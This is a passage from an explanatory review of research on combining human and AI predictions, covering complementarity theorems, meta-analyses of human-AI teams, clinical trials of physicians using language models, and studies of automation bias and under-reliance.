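If the joint loss on each type of case lies between the doctor's and the algorithm's, the pair can't do better than both of its members when one is at least as good on every type of case, or when the weight never varies. In Amin and colleagues' example, this assumption fails. At τ_A = 1, each party's loss is 0.500 but the pair's is 0.467, even though the weights never change. The pair's loss is lower because averaging two estimates partly cancels the errors they don't share. The impossibility results therefore apply better to an overseer who must pick one of two answers than to one who can choose a number in between.

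Donahue and colleagues also found that, on the same assumption, a pair that achieves complementarity can't improve on the unaided doctor for every type of patient. If it did, the algorithm would have to be better than the doctor on every type, and then the pair couldn't beat the algorithm. In the bottom row, the loss for type B rises from 0.35 with the doctor alone to 0.46 with the pair. This raises a fairness concern, and a hospital would want to know whether type B patients tend to be, say, older or poorer than the rest.

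### Why confidence is not enough

Patients don't arrive labelled by type, and the confidence of the doctor and the model is not a safe substitute for that label. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proved that any fixed rule for turning their two probabilities into a yes or a no will sometimes do worse than the less accurate of the two, unless it essentially always follows the same party. This holds even when both are perfectly calibrated. Averaging the probabilities fails in this way, and so does following the more confident party, such as a doctor who is 80% sure when the model is wavering.

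An invented example, built by the method of their proof, shows how.

| Patients | Truth | Doctor's probability of illness | Model's probability of illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Ill | 80% | 100% |
| 12 | Ill | 100% | 80% |
| 2 | Ill | 100% | 40% |
| 2 | Ill | 40% | 100% |
| 3 | Healthy | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | Healthy | 40% | 80% |

The doctor is calibrated. Of the 15 patients to whom she gives an 80% chance of being ill, 12 are ill, and of the five to whom she gives 40%, two are. The model's totals are the same. Each alone diagnoses 29 of the 34 patients correctly. Following the more confident prediction gets only 28 right, and so does averaging, because both rules classify as ill the six healthy patients who received 80% from one and 40% from the other. Anyone who had kept a record of both sets of probabilities and the outcomes would have seen that this pairing always meant a healthy patient,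 and could have diagnosed all 34 correctly.

The theorem means that calibration can't guarantee complementarity, because calibration describes each party separately and the pair's success depends on how their errors coincide. It doesn't imply that complementarity is impossible or even unusual. It covers only yes-or-no decisions scored by accuracy. Under squared error, averaging the two probabilities always does at least as well as the worse party.

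Peng and colleagues identify one exception. A calibrated party who is certain is always right, so one party can decide by default and the other can safely override it, but only when certain. This is Meehl's broken-leg case with certainty required. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because a person who is right in 95% of such cases overall may be right far less often in those where the model disagrees with her. An overseer who feels certain but is sometimes wrong isn't calibrated, so the guarantee doesn't apply to her.

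### Cases a model cannot tell apart

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, present a systematic way to use a joint record. They sort past cases into groups within which none of the available models can predict who has the condition, then check whether experts' judgments still correlate with the actual outcomes inside each group. Where they do, the experts must have information or skill that those models lack, and a formula can use their judgments for that group and ignore them elsewhere. Alur and colleagues prove that the resulting predictions have a lower squared error than those of any of the models, up to a small approximation error. The improvement grows with the covariance between the experts' judgments and the actual outcomes.

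One study compared three radiologists with eight leading algorithms at detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays from 500 patients. Overall, the radiologists did about as well as the algorithms. But all eight algorithms called 148 of the patients positive, including some who were negative according to the majority vote of five other radiologists, which the study treated as the truth. The three radiologists correctly cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of these negatives.

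Simply letting the radiologists decide would have gained almost nothing in accuracy. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had a collapsed lung, so calling everyone positive would have been right 72% of the time. The radiologist who correctly cleared 43% of the patients without a collapsed lung, or 18 people, also missed 17 of those who had one, and so was right 72% of the time as well. The other two radiologists were right about 66% and 72% of the time.

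The radiologists' opinions were still informative. When the radiologist with 18 correct clearances called a patient negative, the chance of a collapsed lung was about 49%, and when she called one positive it was about 79%. That difference would change treatment at a hospital that acts when the chance reaches 60%, but not at one that acts at 10%, which would treat both groups. The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so a doctor who had examined the patient might have added more.

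People who predict less accurately than a model can still add information that the model lacks. In another of Alur and colleagues' tests, volunteers looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed which had succeeded. The best-performing group of volunteers was right 67% of the time, and a statistical model was right 72% of the time. Within each set of photographs that the model scored similarly, the volunteers' guesses still carried information about which groups had succeeded.

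A joint record requires cases with known outcomes, and a hospital that has just installed a new model won't have many. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked what a person must believe about an untested model to be sure of improving on her own judgment. If its predictions track the truth to at least some minimum degree, and its errors don't tend to go in the same direction as hers, a cautious way of adjusting her estimate is guaranteed to help. If their errors do tend to go in the same direction, the guarantee holds only if the model is good enough and her own judgment poor enough to compensate. She is then relying on the model mostly because her own judgment is poor, which Byun and Wilder describe as a step towards automation.

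Data from one comparison of people with GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini suggest that shared errors are common. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.96 on a set of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions of social-science experiment results. Telling the model to reason as a contrarian reduced these to 0.50 and −0.34. That last combination of prompt and task was the only one of twelve to produce a negative correlation, and it lowered the error of the best human-based estimate by about 6%. These are older models, but there is little reason to expect a stronger one to make independent errors merely because someone asks it to.

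### Does the model win in the end?

Amin and colleagues conclude from their model that automation will eventually be unavoidable if predictive models keep improving and people keep using them as they do now. Whenever the overlap is positive, the model alone beats a person who ignores the overlap once τ_A is high enough. The argument assumes that people never learn to use the model better and that the information available to the model stays fixed.

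If people learned to use a model perfectly, the pair would never do worse than the model alone, so any lead the model has over the pair comes entirely from misuse. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people who saw the right answers after each round adjusted their reliance to a model's accuracy within a few rounds, but notes that such feedback may be rare in practice. In the experiment behind *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants received recommendations but no explicit feedback, and showed no learning overall.

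Feedback on right and wrong answers also teaches people mainly how accurate a model is. To stop double-counting clues, they need to know which of their own the model has already used, and they can't learn that from a tally of its mistakes. A model's large advantage in accuracy may even erode people's habit of correcting it, a "dominance trap" that Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) describe in seven clinical case studies in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*

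Even if people learned to use the model's predictions perfectly, at τ_A = 1.5 the pair's loss would be 0.397, compared with 0.400 for the model alone. Few organisations would pay a reviewer for so small a gain. The person has only five clues that the model lacks, and getting better at weighing predictions doesn't add more. So the model doesn't have to overtake the pair if people learn, but that gives little reason to keep the person.

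The assumption about information matters more. Amin and colleagues argue that if a model draws clues at random from a fixed pool, it gains old and new ones in constant proportion, so λ stays constant as the model improves. Kong and colleagues' estimates fit this only loosely. Overlap varied by subject, from about 0.20 in mathematics to almost zero in moral reasoning, as one would expect if it depended on the domain. But it also differed between GPT-4o and Llama on the same kinds of question.

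A fixed pool of clues also limits how precise the model can become, which the word "unavoidable" obscures. Suppose 14 of the person's 50 clues in the worked example come from examining the patient and the model can't get them. If the overlap stays at 0.6, the other 36 clues make up 60% of the model's pool, so it can collect at most 60 clues. Its precision would then reach at most 1.2, just below the 1.21 it needs to overtake the pair. Even a person who double-counts every shared clue would still be worth including, however good the model became at using its data. If the model could reach all 50 of her clues, it would overtake the pair well before it had exhausted the pool.

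Having information that the model can't get is therefore a more reliable reason to keep a person involved than skill at judging the model's output. This advantage may not last, since a hospital that feeds bedside notes and sensor readings into the model gives it some of the information that only the doctor had. Amin and colleagues suggest reducing overlap directly by training models to predict what people miss. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) provides some support for this, finding that models with more of the information people lacked produced larger improvements over the person alone. The doctor can also reduce overlap by spending less time rereading the scan that the model has already analyzed and more time with the patient.

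## How joint decisions have performed in experiments

People who see a model's predictions usually decide better than they would alone. But in most experiments where the model alone outperformed people alone, people who saw its predictions did not outperform the model.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured how well people performed alone, the model alone and the two together. Many experiments had several conditions, which gave 370 comparisons. The paper put these on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary). If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a gain of five points.

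| Comparisons | Pair against the better of the two | Pair against the person alone | Pair against the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (370) | −0.23 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Model stronger (249) | −0.54 | 0.74 | −0.53 |
| Person stronger (121) | 0.46 | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| Deciding (336) | −0.27 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Creating (34) | 0.19 | 0.52 | 1.07 |

The overall loss against the better of the person or the model alone has a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gain over the person alone is larger, but beating the person alone is easier because, as *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out, many studies gave people advice from a model more accurate than they were. A referee in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* noted that Google and Word also improve people's performance, and was unsure whether to call this kind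 of gain synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues had called it "weak synergy" and renamed it "human augmentation".

The last column matters most for oversight. The average gain over the model alone was 0.30, with a confidence interval that just includes zero, and it came entirely from experiments in which the person performed better than the model. In the other two thirds of the comparisons, adding a person made the results worse. These comparisons are probably the most like real oversight, because organisations seldom install a model they know is less accurate than their staff.

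Most oversight of predictions also belongs with the deciding tasks, in which people chose among fixed options or gave a number. In the creating tasks, people produced something open-ended, such as a text. The gain in creating tasks could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes a lot of routine filling-in that people can hand over. Handing work over doesn't always help. In one experiment, people who wrote summaries by themselves scored 5.8 out of 7, and people who edited a model's summaries scored 5.5.

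### Fake reviews and birds

In a 2023 experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as their example, people working with a model beat both people alone and the model alone only on the task where people were more accurate than the model. The experiment used the same interface, participant pool and model accuracy (73%) for each task. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the model, so they would have done better to copy its answers. When classifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the model.

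A rough calculation suggests that people could have gained about as much from the model's help on reviews as on birds. If the people's errors and the model's were independent, at least one of the two would have been right on 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. Someone who always recognised the right answer when either had it would have beaten the better of the two by about 15 points on reviews and about 14 on birds. People working with the model actually scored nine points above the better of the two on birds and four points below it on reviews. The errors may not have been independent, but on this estimate the results differed because people were better at choosing between their own answer and the model's on birds than on reviews.

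Vaccaro and colleagues offer a similar hypothesis, that people who are worse than a model at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. Another possible reason is that the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they studied, even when the model was more accurate. Few experiments let the model make the final decision. In one that did, physical therapists reviewed a model's analysis of each patient and gave it feedback on particular features, and the model then made the assessment. The model's assessments were 93% accurate, compared with 75% for the therapists and 87% for the model without their feedback. This is only one experiment, but it shows that an expert can contribute without making the final decision.

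### How much weight the average can bear

Most of the models in these experiments are now old. The pair's results against the better of the person or the model alone improved from −0.56 in 2020 and −0.47 in 2021 to 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in 2023. The pair's gain over the person alone stayed between 0.58 and 0.81, while its result against the model alone rose from −0.21 in 2020 to 0.82 in 2022 and 0.67 in 2023. The later experiments therefore seem to have used models that were weaker relative to the people. Pairs do better in that case, so the improvement needn't mean that people had learned to work with models more effectively.

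Many participants were lay people, and 164 of the comparisons came from crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. The loss was 0.29 for crowdworkers and 0.14 for everyone else, but this difference could be due to chance. Using crowdworkers may explain part of the loss, but there is little evidence that it explains most of it.

The benchmark is also hard to beat because Vaccaro and colleagues identified the better party from the results of each experiment. If a person and a model are equally good, luck will usually put one of them ahead, and the pair is then compared with whichever was lucky. This lowers the average somewhat. It matters less where the gap between person and model is wide, as with the fake reviews, and an organisation can often find out in advance which party is stronger by running a trial.

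Another referee objected that average performance is the wrong thing to measure. Models already beat people on average at predicting who will break bail conditions and at some radiology tasks, the referee wrote, but people stay involved because of worries about rare failures. Even an error rate of 0.1% can cripple a software system. The editors of Nature Human Behaviour specifically asked for a response to this objection. Vaccaro and colleagues added the comparison with the person alone and recommended scores that weight each error by its severity.

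That reply is a concession, but it doesn't test the point. A comparison with the unaided person can't show whether she catches the model's rare mistakes. Most of the experiments were also too small to show this. Some tested people on as few as 15 images, and the larger ones used about 500. A failure that happens once in a thousand cases would appear an average of 0.5 times in 500 images. But the same lack of evidence weakens the referee's argument, which depends on people catching such failures. Bainbridge's operators, who had to watch for events that almost never happened, were poorly placed to catch them.

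### Newer models, similar losses

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI (systems that produce text or images). By October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. People with a model did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of the people or the model working alone (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Without the most unusual experiments, the loss shrinks to −0.20, close to the 2024 result.

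The same three researchers ran both analyses, so this is not fully independent confirmation. They also had AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the numbers. When a model from a different company rechecked samples of 30 papers, its decisions matched 90% of those from the first screening and 83% of those from the full reading, and it found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. A bigger limitation is that only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, from 54 experiments, included how the model performed alone.

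Pairs of people and models did better when each handled different parts of the work. Those experiments may have differed from the others in other ways too, so Vaccaro and colleagues treat the benefit of dividing the work as a hypothesis for future trials.

Riedl and Weidmann (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*. They reanalysed answers from 667 people in the ChatBench experiment, which Kong and colleagues also used. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama alone 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty and each person's ability, they estimated that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. People using GPT-4o were also more accurate than GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that the model couldn't answer by itself, which is hard to explain if they were just copying its answers.

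Kong and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same experiment, mainly, it seems, because they reported different scores for the models alone. GPT-4o scored 88.4%, above the people who used it, and Llama scored 78.7%, about level with the people who used it. The two papers' figures for Llama differ by 40 points. Different test conditions seem a likelier cause than the somewhat different sets of answers the papers analysed, which can hardly account for so large a gap. A model that has to reply with a single letter often fails at a calculation that it would get right if it wrote out the steps, as it normally does in conversation. If that happened here, Llama could have answered some of the questions it "couldn't answer" if it had been asked normally, and part of the apparent synergy came from the model alone. A fair test would let the model answer alone under the conditions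 in which people will use it.

Riedl and Weidmann also reanalysed an older experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed advice from a model, with explanations, and couldn't reply to it, which is closer to how most overseers receive predictions. The advice helped people where the model was right, but on every question the model got wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people who worked alone. People with advice achieved only 21–38% of the gain they could have made by always choosing the better of their own answer and the model's. The original study had found that people with advice did better than either people or the model alone. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the questions as a sample from a larger pool, this held for two tasks that involved judging a text's sentiment but not for logical reasoning.

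In the ChatBench data, the people who did best alone did not always do best with a model. At least 38% of the variation in people's ability to work with a model was unrelated to how well they did alone, and those who were better at inferring what information the model had benefited more from using it. If this is also true of professionals, a hospital's most accurate radiologist may not be the best one to oversee a model.

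### Physicians with language models

In 2024, Goh and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Half the physicians had GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and half had only the reference sources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that each physician had an hour for up to six cases and earned points for the list of possible diagnoses, the findings for and against them, and the next steps. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4, 74% for those without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

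The adjusted difference between the two groups of physicians was two points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that this rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians might have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial tested none of these explanations.

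Later trials had better results. In a trial of patient management with 92 physicians, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. *From Tool to Teammate* (2026) reports a trial in which 70 clinicians made diagnoses either with usual resources or with a model they consulted before or after forming their own opinion. The table shows the two diagnostic trials alongside Chanda and colleagues' before-and-after study of CORA.

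| Study | Physicians without the model | Physicians with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (50 physicians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* (70 clinicians) | 75% | 85% (model first), 82% (model second) | 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues (46 physicians) | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

Few trials have tested how much language models help physicians, and the benefit varies a lot. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten that qualified. Only two could be combined to estimate the effect on scores for diagnosis and management. The average gain was 4.9 points, but a new study's result would probably fall anywhere between a loss of 32 points and a gain of 41. In the studies that also tested the model alone, physicians with a model didn't always beat it.

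These trials test only part of what a physician does. Physicians and model read the same written cases, with no patient to examine or question, so the physicians had no information that the model lacked. The scoring in Goh and colleagues' trial may also have favoured the model, since a physician who reaches the right diagnosis loses points for not writing down every finding for and against it. The trials are therefore good evidence that physicians don't make full use of a model's answers, but weaker evidence that they would add nothing at the bedside. Extra information might not help them there either, as it seldom helped the experts in Grove and Meehl's collection.

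### What changes the effect in clinical studies

Joint decisions look better in reviews that count favourable studies. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that 121 (86%) reported positive results. They warn against treating this as a measure of effectiveness, because a positive result could mean greater accuracy, faster work or just that clinicians liked the system. Of the 67 studies of diagnosis that compared clinicians with and without a model, only 36 also reported how the model did alone. Strong and colleagues cite a separate analysis of 52 clinical studies, which found that models can improve clinicians' performance but that full complementarity is uncommon.

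Models seem most likely to help when they do a limited part of the job, such as marking a suspicious area or putting urgent cases first. Frequent false alarms were counterproductive and gave clinicians more to review. Studies in which clinicians were trained to use the system reported better diagnoses, particularly among novices.

The evidence is mixed on whether experts or non-experts gain more from AI assistance. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Experts and non-experts gained about equally in nine studies, non-experts gained more in six, and experts gained more in two. Experts tended to trust the models less. This makes them less likely to follow a model's errors but also less likely to accept its correct predictions,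 so whether it helps depends on how good they are compared with the model. Experts who are better than the model lose little by ignoring it, but there will be fewer of them as models improve.

Whether the advice was correct had a much more consistent effect. Wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of the ten studies that Jackson and colleagues counted. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Yu, Moehring and others, in which a model's predictions didn't improve radiologists' diagnoses from chest X-rays overall. This may be partly because the radiologists and the model worked from the same images, so their information overlapped.

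Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and 12 used simulated models whose advice the researchers had written or controlled. Of the 26 studies of treatment decisions in Strong and colleagues' review, four measured clinical outcomes for patients. Jackson and colleagues mention two trials of models in hospital care, in which clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with what they already thought, and patients' outcomes didn't change.

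## Following and overriding a model

People can rely on a model too much or too little, and the same person may do both in one day. Reliance is the behaviour of following a model's prediction, whereas trust is an attitude that may or may not lead to reliance. For example, a benefits clerk who distrusts a risk score may still follow it to avoid paperwork, and a surgeon who trusts a model may override it because she has information about the patient that was not among the model's inputs.

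Reliance also differs from agreement. If a doctor decides that a tumour is malignant and then sees that the model predicted the same, she hasn't relied on the model, even though her recorded decision matches its prediction. To observe reliance, researchers need to estimate what the person would have decided without the model. They can record her answer before she sees the prediction, have her judge the same cases with and without it some weeks apart, or compare groups randomly assigned to see it or not.

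### Two rates

In the 100-case example, following the model would correct the person's error in 16 of the 22 disagreements and introduce an error in the other six. She can therefore go wrong by following a wrong prediction (over-reliance) or by rejecting a right one (under-reliance).

Suppose she accepts 12 of the 16 corrections (75%) and resists two of the six misleading predictions (33%). Adding the 74 cases that she and the model both got right from the start, she gets 88 right, which is more than she would alone (80) but fewer than the model (90). If she still accepted 12 corrections, she would have to resist at least five of the six misleading predictions to beat the model.

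Her final answers match the model's in 94 cases, but 78 of those answers already matched before she saw any predictions. She changed her answer in only 16 cases, so the 94 matches overstate how much she depended on the model. The number of changes is also a poor measure of how well she used it, because other people could make 16 changes with very different results.

| 16 changes of answer | Corrections accepted (of 16) | Misleading predictions resisted (of 6) | Right answers |
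|---|---|---|---|
| Worst possible choice | 10 | 0 | 84 |
| Random choice (on average) | 11.6 | 1.6 | 87.3 |
| The person in the example | 12 | 2 | 88 |
| Best possible choice | 16 | 6 | 96 |

If someone changes her answers at random, the two rates add up to 100% on average, however often she changes them. Here they add up to 108%, so she is barely better than chance at telling good advice from bad.

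The physicians who used CORA were more discerning. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases, or 65%. When CORA was right and they were wrong, they accepted its answer in about 104 of 171 cases, or 61%, judging by their final score and assuming that they kept every answer on which both had been right and gained none where both had been wrong. On that assumption, they lost about 67 right answers by rejecting good advice and 17 by accepting bad advice. Under-reliance lost them more answers because CORA was right in most of the disagreements.

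### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for evidence. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of error it can lead to. A person makes an omission error when she misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, and a commission error when she adopts a wrong output without checking it properly. Most experiments that give people advice measure commission errors.

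Some of the largest effects come from a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, after seeing ratings that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The figures were 81% and 25% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82% and 46% for very experienced ones.

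It is hard to know whether real software would mislead radiologists this much. Anyone who spent months using a product with so many errors would probably learn to distrust it. But users of a product that was wrong only once in 200 cases might become so confident in it that they stopped looking for errors.

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested advice that people could ignore. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference sources. A random half received error-free recommendations. The other half received recommendations that contained deliberate errors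 for three of the six cases.

Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with partly wrong advice averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with partly wrong advice. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. That is a big effect for optional advice that only about 70% of the participants consulted, according to NEJM Clinician.

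These physicians were clearly still susceptible to bad advice after training. But every participant had received the training, so untrained physicians might have done even worse. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested another possible remedy, a behavioural nudge, on 72 AI-trained physicians.

### What a 7% bias rate means

Rosbach and colleagues found a much lower rate of automation bias among pathologists, but they calculated it differently. They asked 28 trained experts to estimate what share of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. The system was accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. They counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for direct DNA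 sequencing. A pathologist who overestimates the share may send a sample with too little tumour DNA, and the test may miss a mutation that matters for treatment.

In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or 7%, a pathologist who had been right without help was wrong after seeing a wrong prediction. But the 560 include all the estimates for which the system was right or the pathologist had already been wrong, and this kind of error was impossible in those cases. By the same measure, the person in the 100-case example has an automation bias rate of only 4%, although she follows four of the six misleading predictions. The 7% therefore doesn't measure how often the pathologists resisted misleading advice, and it can't be compared with the mammography results, which count only cases with wrong suggestions.

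Some of the 38 errors might have happened without the system. Pathologists vary a lot when they estimate tumour cells by eye, so one who says 23% could easily say 27% two weeks later. The experts had the system's help for all of their second estimates, so the experiment can't separate this variation from the effect of the advice. Overall, the system made their estimates more accurate.

When the answer is a number, a person can also follow a model partway. A common measure of this is the weight of advice:

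weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's estimate − first estimate).

The weight of advice measures how far a person moves from her first estimate towards the model's. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the model, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted its answer. Suppose a pathologist first estimates 20% tumour cells, the model estimates 40% and she settles on 30%. Her weight of advice is 0.5. If the true share is 22%, her final estimate is on the wrong side of the 25% threshold, and she makes a consequential mistake even though she moved only halfway towards the model's estimate.

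Anchoring is the pull towards a number that someone has just seen. Rosbach and colleagues found that the system's estimate influenced experts' final answers almost as much as their own first estimates did. Its influence grew under time pressure, which also made errors from automation bias larger, though not more frequent. Experts who had more experience, or who had been more confident in their unaided estimates, relied on the system less.

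Giving substantial weight to a model's advice can be right. The right weight is 0.5 if the person's and the model's estimates are independent and about equally accurate, and usually lower if the model is less accurate or its information overlaps with the person's. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards other people's advice on average, and a study of cancer risk in which general practitioners moved about 54% of the way towards an AI system's estimate. The tasks were different, so these results don't show that people prefer advice from machines, but they are evidence against a general reluctance to use it.

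Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI system when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. But more deference does not necessarily lead to worse decisions. In the trial of 70 clinicians described in *From Tool to Teammate*, those who consulted the model first scored slightly higher than those who consulted it second.

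Evidence from ordinary practice is scarcer, and some of it is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of PreA, a chatbot that assisted with consultations. The researchers tested whether a classifier could distinguish the notes of physicians in the PreA groups from those of physicians without it. The classifier did little better than chance, and there was no significant difference in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. The researchers take this as evidence that physicians weren't simply adopting what the chatbot wrote. That seems reasonable, but the notes would also look alike if the physicians ignored the chatbot or mostly agreed with it anyway, and the comparison doesn't show what they did when it was wrong.

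### Rejecting right advice

People also reject predictions that are better than their own judgment. In an earlier lie-detection experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere, a model alone was 69% accurate, but when people could overrule or adjust its predictions, accuracy fell to about chance.

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, tested what makes people reject an AI lie detector's judgment. They showed 373 online participants ten written statements each, half true and half deceptive, on subjects such as a car accident or a missed deadline at work. Each statement came with a prediction from a fictitious model, on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to 50 (certainly true). One group's model had 89% accuracy and the other's had 54%, barely better than guessing.

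Participants followed the more accurate model more closely, but they deviated more from high-confidence predictions, especially when the model predicted a lie. The researchers had expected the opposite for the accurate model. Human involvement either worsened the models' performance or made no difference. Laypeople usually can't tell lies from truth better than chance, so the participants had little to add to a model that was right 89% of the time. They also tended to overestimate their ability to detect lies, which partly explains why they deviated.

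Two features of the experiment make the effect of confidence harder to interpret. The researchers assigned confidence levels at random, so very confident predictions were no more likely to be right than less confident ones, though participants had no reason to expect this. Very confident predictions also lie near the end of the scale, so people who prefer moderate answers will deviate from them most. Neither feature explains why people were especially reluctant to accept confident predictions of deception.

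Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and that accusing someone of lying has negative social consequences. Reluctance to accuse may have more to do with values than with distrust of the model. If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed lie, a person should accuse only when the chance of a lie is above 90%. She could fully believe a model that puts the chance at 89% and still not accuse. In principle, this shouldn't have affected the experiment, which asked people to judge the truth, not to act on their judgment. But people may not separate the two. An insurer that records only how often its staff reject a fraud model's flags couldn't tell whether they disbelieved the model or believed it and chose not to accuse.

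People's reluctance to accuse also depends on whether they choose to see the prediction. Loconte and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by von Schenk and others in which people were less willing to accuse without a lie-detection algorithm. Those who chose to see the algorithm's predictions were more likely to follow its accusations than those who saw them automatically. This may be because people who ask for advice already have doubts or are more inclined to follow it. Either way, results from people shown predictions automatically may not apply to a workplace where staff decide whether to open the tool.

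### The machine or the advice

Algorithm aversion means rejecting advice from an algorithm that one would have accepted from a person. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, whatever its source. Someone who ignores all advice, from people and machines alike, relies too little on a good model but isn't averse to algorithms in particular. The lie-detection experiment shows under-reliance, but it does not show algorithm aversion because nobody received the same predictions from a human expert.

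Parker (2026), in *Humans Monitoring AI*, describes an experiment by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, published in PNAS Nexus, in which education experts reviewed recommended grades for the same student work. Some experts believed that an AI system had recommended the grades, and others believed that a human grader had. When a recommended grade was harsher than the expert would have given, the expert raised it more if it was labelled as coming from an AI. Parker reports that the resulting gap in fairness was 22% larger under the AI label, but this is a relative figure and doesn't show how many points a student gained.

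Because the labels were assigned at random, the study is good evidence that people treat identical advice differently depending on its source. It doesn't show which group of experts graded better. The experts may have corrected the supposed AI too much, or deferred too much to a supposed colleague's harsh grades. Either way, a student's grade depended partly on a label unrelated to the student's work.

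Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu make the related objection to studies of automation bias that wrong advice misleads people whatever its source. A physician who reads a confident but mistaken diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may also stop looking for alternatives. Qazi and colleagues can't rule out this explanation, since every physician in their trial had access to advice from ChatGPT. The mammography experiment has the same limitation, because all the radiologists believed that the suggestions came from an AI product.

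A control group that received the same wrong recommendations under the name of a human specialist would show whether the errors were specific to machine advice. If these physicians lost as many points as those who believed the advice came from ChatGPT, the errors would reflect a general tendency to defer to advice. If they lost fewer, people would be trusting the machine more than the specialist. The grading experiment suggests that they could even lose more, with people resisting a machine more than a colleague, though grading a student's work is very different from diagnosing a patient.

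The 14-point difference in Qazi and colleagues' trial combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of the help that correct advice would have given. Separating the two would require a group that received no advice. If unaided physicians would have scored 73% on these cases, the partly wrong advice did no net harm, but if they would have scored 85%, the wrong advice caused the whole difference. The mammography figures have the same problem, because the radiologists' scores of about 80% came from cases where they received correct suggestions.

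Even if Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right, a hospital that installs a model gives its doctors a new source of wrong advice. Their objection matters more for the choice of remedy. Teaching physicians how language models fail would do little about a habit of deferring to any confident opinion, whereas requiring them to look for contrary evidence before accepting a diagnosis might also help with colleagues' mistakes. The objection is also a reason to compare the model's error rate with that of the colleagues a doctor would otherwise consult.

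### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

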